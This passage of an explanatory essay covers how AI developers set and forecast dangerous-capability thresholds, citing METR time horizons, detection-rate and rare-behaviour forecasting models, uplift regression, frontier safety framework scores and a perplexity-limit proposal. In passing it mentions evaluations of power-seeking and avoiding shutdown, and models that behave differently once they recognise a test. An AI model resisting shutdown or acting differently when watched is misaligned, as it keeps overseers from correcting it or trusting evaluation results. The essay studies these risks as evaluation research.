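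METR's data allow a rough check. With a threshold of 40 hours, the 22% alert would be at 8.7 hours and the 8% alert at 3.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the higher alert level in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 had passed the lower one by November 2025. METR reported models with week-long horizons in November 2026. The higher alert would therefore have come at most nine months before the crossing, and the lower one at most about a year before. Both lead times may have been somewhat shorter, because METR could not reliably measure the strongest models' horizons after May. A buffer that looks extreme would thus have given a developer a reasonable time to prepare.

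### How late tests report a crossing

The buffer calculation assumes that a test result is equally likely to be too high or too low, but tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how much this underestimation delays a warning.

They place all dangers on a single scale and assume that evaluators report the highest level at which a test finds something. The function $r(u)$ is the sensitivity of the tests at danger level $u$. If a model has reached level $y$, beyond a threshold at $y^*$, the chance that the tests have still not revealed the crossing is

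$$P(\text{missed}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

If the sensitivity $k$ is constant, this equals $e^{-k(y-y^*)}$. The reported level is also below the true level by about $1/k$ on average, so a developer using the buffer formula should add $1/k$ to its latest result.

Bova and colleagues illustrate the model with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and danger that rises by one unit per period. With a sensitivity of 2, evaluators detect the crossing after half a period on average. With a sensitivity of 0.5, they need about one and a half periods and have an 8% chance of never detecting it.

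The results are much worse if the tests become weak at higher levels. When sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the weaker ones. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested range, the chance exceeds 80%. METR's task suite had this weakness in 2026. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests near current abilities, which help developers see models approaching the threshold, and harder ones for later, which help them detect sudden jumps sooner.

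The model is more useful for deciding which tests to build than for calculating a real delay. Nobody knows how sensitive existing evaluations are, and Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer this from published ones. They also assume that tests never produce false alarms, which are one of the main drawbacks of early warning, so more sensitive tests always look better in the model. Its single scale of danger is doubtful too, since an AI system can be far ahead in hacking and ordinary in biology. They acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

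### Predicting rare behaviour from small samples

Some dangers depend less on future models than on how many people use the current one. A developer may try a few thousand prompts before release, and users may then send billions. If none of the $n$ test prompts produces a failure, the $3/n$ rule gives only an upper limit on the average failure rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same tests by measuring how close each prompt came to producing a failure.

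For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, even if this is one in a million. They then look at how the highest probability in a sample grows with the size of the sample. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that it should roughly follow

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-\gamma}$$

where $Q(n)$ is the probability for the worst prompt among $n$, and $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The researchers estimate the constants from the ten riskiest prompts in the test set and extend the line to larger samples.

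Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If $Q$ is the worst prompt's chance, $-\ln Q$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce dangerous instructions about one time in 60, and the worst of a million about one time in 15. The developer might have seen no dangerous instructions in its original tests.

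Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but some forecasts were so far off that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Underestimates matter because they give a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

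The method also worked well when tested on misaligned actions such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off, but only on multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what an agent would do during a long task.

The main weakness is that the test prompts must resemble the ones the model will receive later. Attackers change their prompts when earlier ones fail, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, and they extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000. Going from a thousand prompts to a billion would require a factor of a million. Monitoring after release could help, because a developer could refit the curve to real use and check whether the worst cases were getting closer to failure.

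### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Trials that measure uplift directly are too slow to repeat for every model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest predicting the result from cheaper tests with a regression:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Here $U$ is the uplift, each $B$ is a benchmark score, and each $\beta$ is how much the predicted uplift changes with that score. Researchers would estimate the coefficients from past trials, using different benchmarks for biology and hacking. A developer could then calculate the expected uplift of a minor update within days. It could run a new trial as a spot check, or if the prediction passed a set limit.

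Vaccaro and colleagues propose this method but have not fitted it, and the past trials they review would make that difficult. Only five of the nine public evaluations they list report a numerical uplift, and those five involve several different tasks. No single trial has results for more than three models on the same task. A regression with three benchmarks could fit three results perfectly even if they were mostly noise. The results are also quite noisy. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's help with planning a biological weapon in one trial and about 1.5 in another.

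The ratio is also unstable when few people succeed without AI. If one person in a control group of 100 succeeds, a second success would halve the measured uplift, and if nobody does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite uplift as a warning that the model gives people an entirely new ability, but this makes sense only if the control group is large enough to show that people lacked that ability without AI.

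Even with more data, the relationship might not last. Models that matched expert virologists on written questions gave novices no clear advantage in the 2025 laboratory trial. A regression based on trials of written plans would have predicted much more help than those novices received. The method could still help in choosing which models to put through a full trial, but a low prediction would be a poor reason to skip the trial.

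### Fixed lines or expected crossings

Supporters of fixed thresholds want developers to state in advance which test results will require which protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes an ideal version, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer would pair a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable standard for its safeguards. If a model reached the risk indicator, the developer would have to meet the safeguard standard or pause. Outsiders could check both figures, and a company under commercial pressure would have less room to reinterpret a bad result.

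Anthropic gave up tests specified in advance because they can miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger requires. Its own experience supports the second concern. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could complete half of a set of simple tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that this level of ability did not justify the safeguards and made the threshold a checkpoint that would prompt more tests. Anthropic may well have been right, but a company that has to obey a threshold is poorly placed to judge whether it is too strict. Changing a threshold is also much easier to defend before a model reaches it than afterwards.

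A rule that lets a developer act on expected threshold crossings, such as Anthropic's "observe or expect" rule for research, gives earlier warning but leaves the developer more discretion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends a compromise in which decision-makers must revise their forecasts after certain concrete observations. Its examples include an AI system independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. After either event, governments would have to reconsider any plan that assumed slow progress. The paper also advises combining several imperfect signals instead of looking for a single definitive one.

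A developer could make its expectations checkable by stating them as probabilities. It would publish its latest measurement, the growth rate it assumes, the uncertainty in both, and the highest chance it will accept of crossing the threshold before the next test. In the earlier example, the chance of crossing was 41%, so a developer with a 5% limit would have to act at once. Outsiders could recalculate the 41% figure with a different growth rate.

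The acceptable chance should depend on what the developer has to do. A 5% chance may justify preparing classifiers or restricting access, which a company can reverse, while stopping a large training run might need stronger evidence. Such a rule still needs a threshold in measurable units, and nobody has a good one for biological weapons.

### How few frameworks give numbers

Most companies are far from publishing such figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

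The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop theirs. But a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The same framework would score only 39% on risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. That suggests companies lack both good methods for setting thresholds and the will to publish them. The assessment covers what companies have written down, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

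It also found that most frameworks do little to address risks that nobody has yet identified. Numerical thresholds can't fix this, because a company can only set a threshold for a danger it already knows about, as OpenAI's experience with sycophancy showed.

### Perplexity as a limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that every developer could use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

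Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers to use more reinforcement learning.

Perplexity has real advantages as an early warning. Developers can measure it early in training and predict it from smaller models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's loss. Perplexity follows directly from loss:

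$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A developer could therefore estimate before a large training run whether the model would pass an agreed limit, then check the forecast as the run progressed, which would be harder with most other measures of ability.

However, small differences in perplexity can accompany large differences in ability. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, or a perplexity of about 7.3, and Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, or a perplexity of about 7.0, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. Under the same formula, no model could go below a perplexity of about 5.4, so successive limits would have to fit into a narrow range, and small measurement errors would matter more and more. Perplexity also depends on the text used, so developers would need a shared sample that none of their models had seen in training.

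Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is the most serious objection to a perplexity limit. DeepSeek roughly doubled its model's score on a mathematics competition by training it to reason, and that training did not require the model to get better at predicting ordinary text. Under a perplexity limit, a developer could stop improving its base model just before the limit and use its remaining compute for this kind of training. The model could then become much better at hacking or research without reaching the limit. Perplexity might still work as an early filter for deciding which models to test, as Heim and Koessler proposed for training compute, but a policy would also need limits on measured capabilities.
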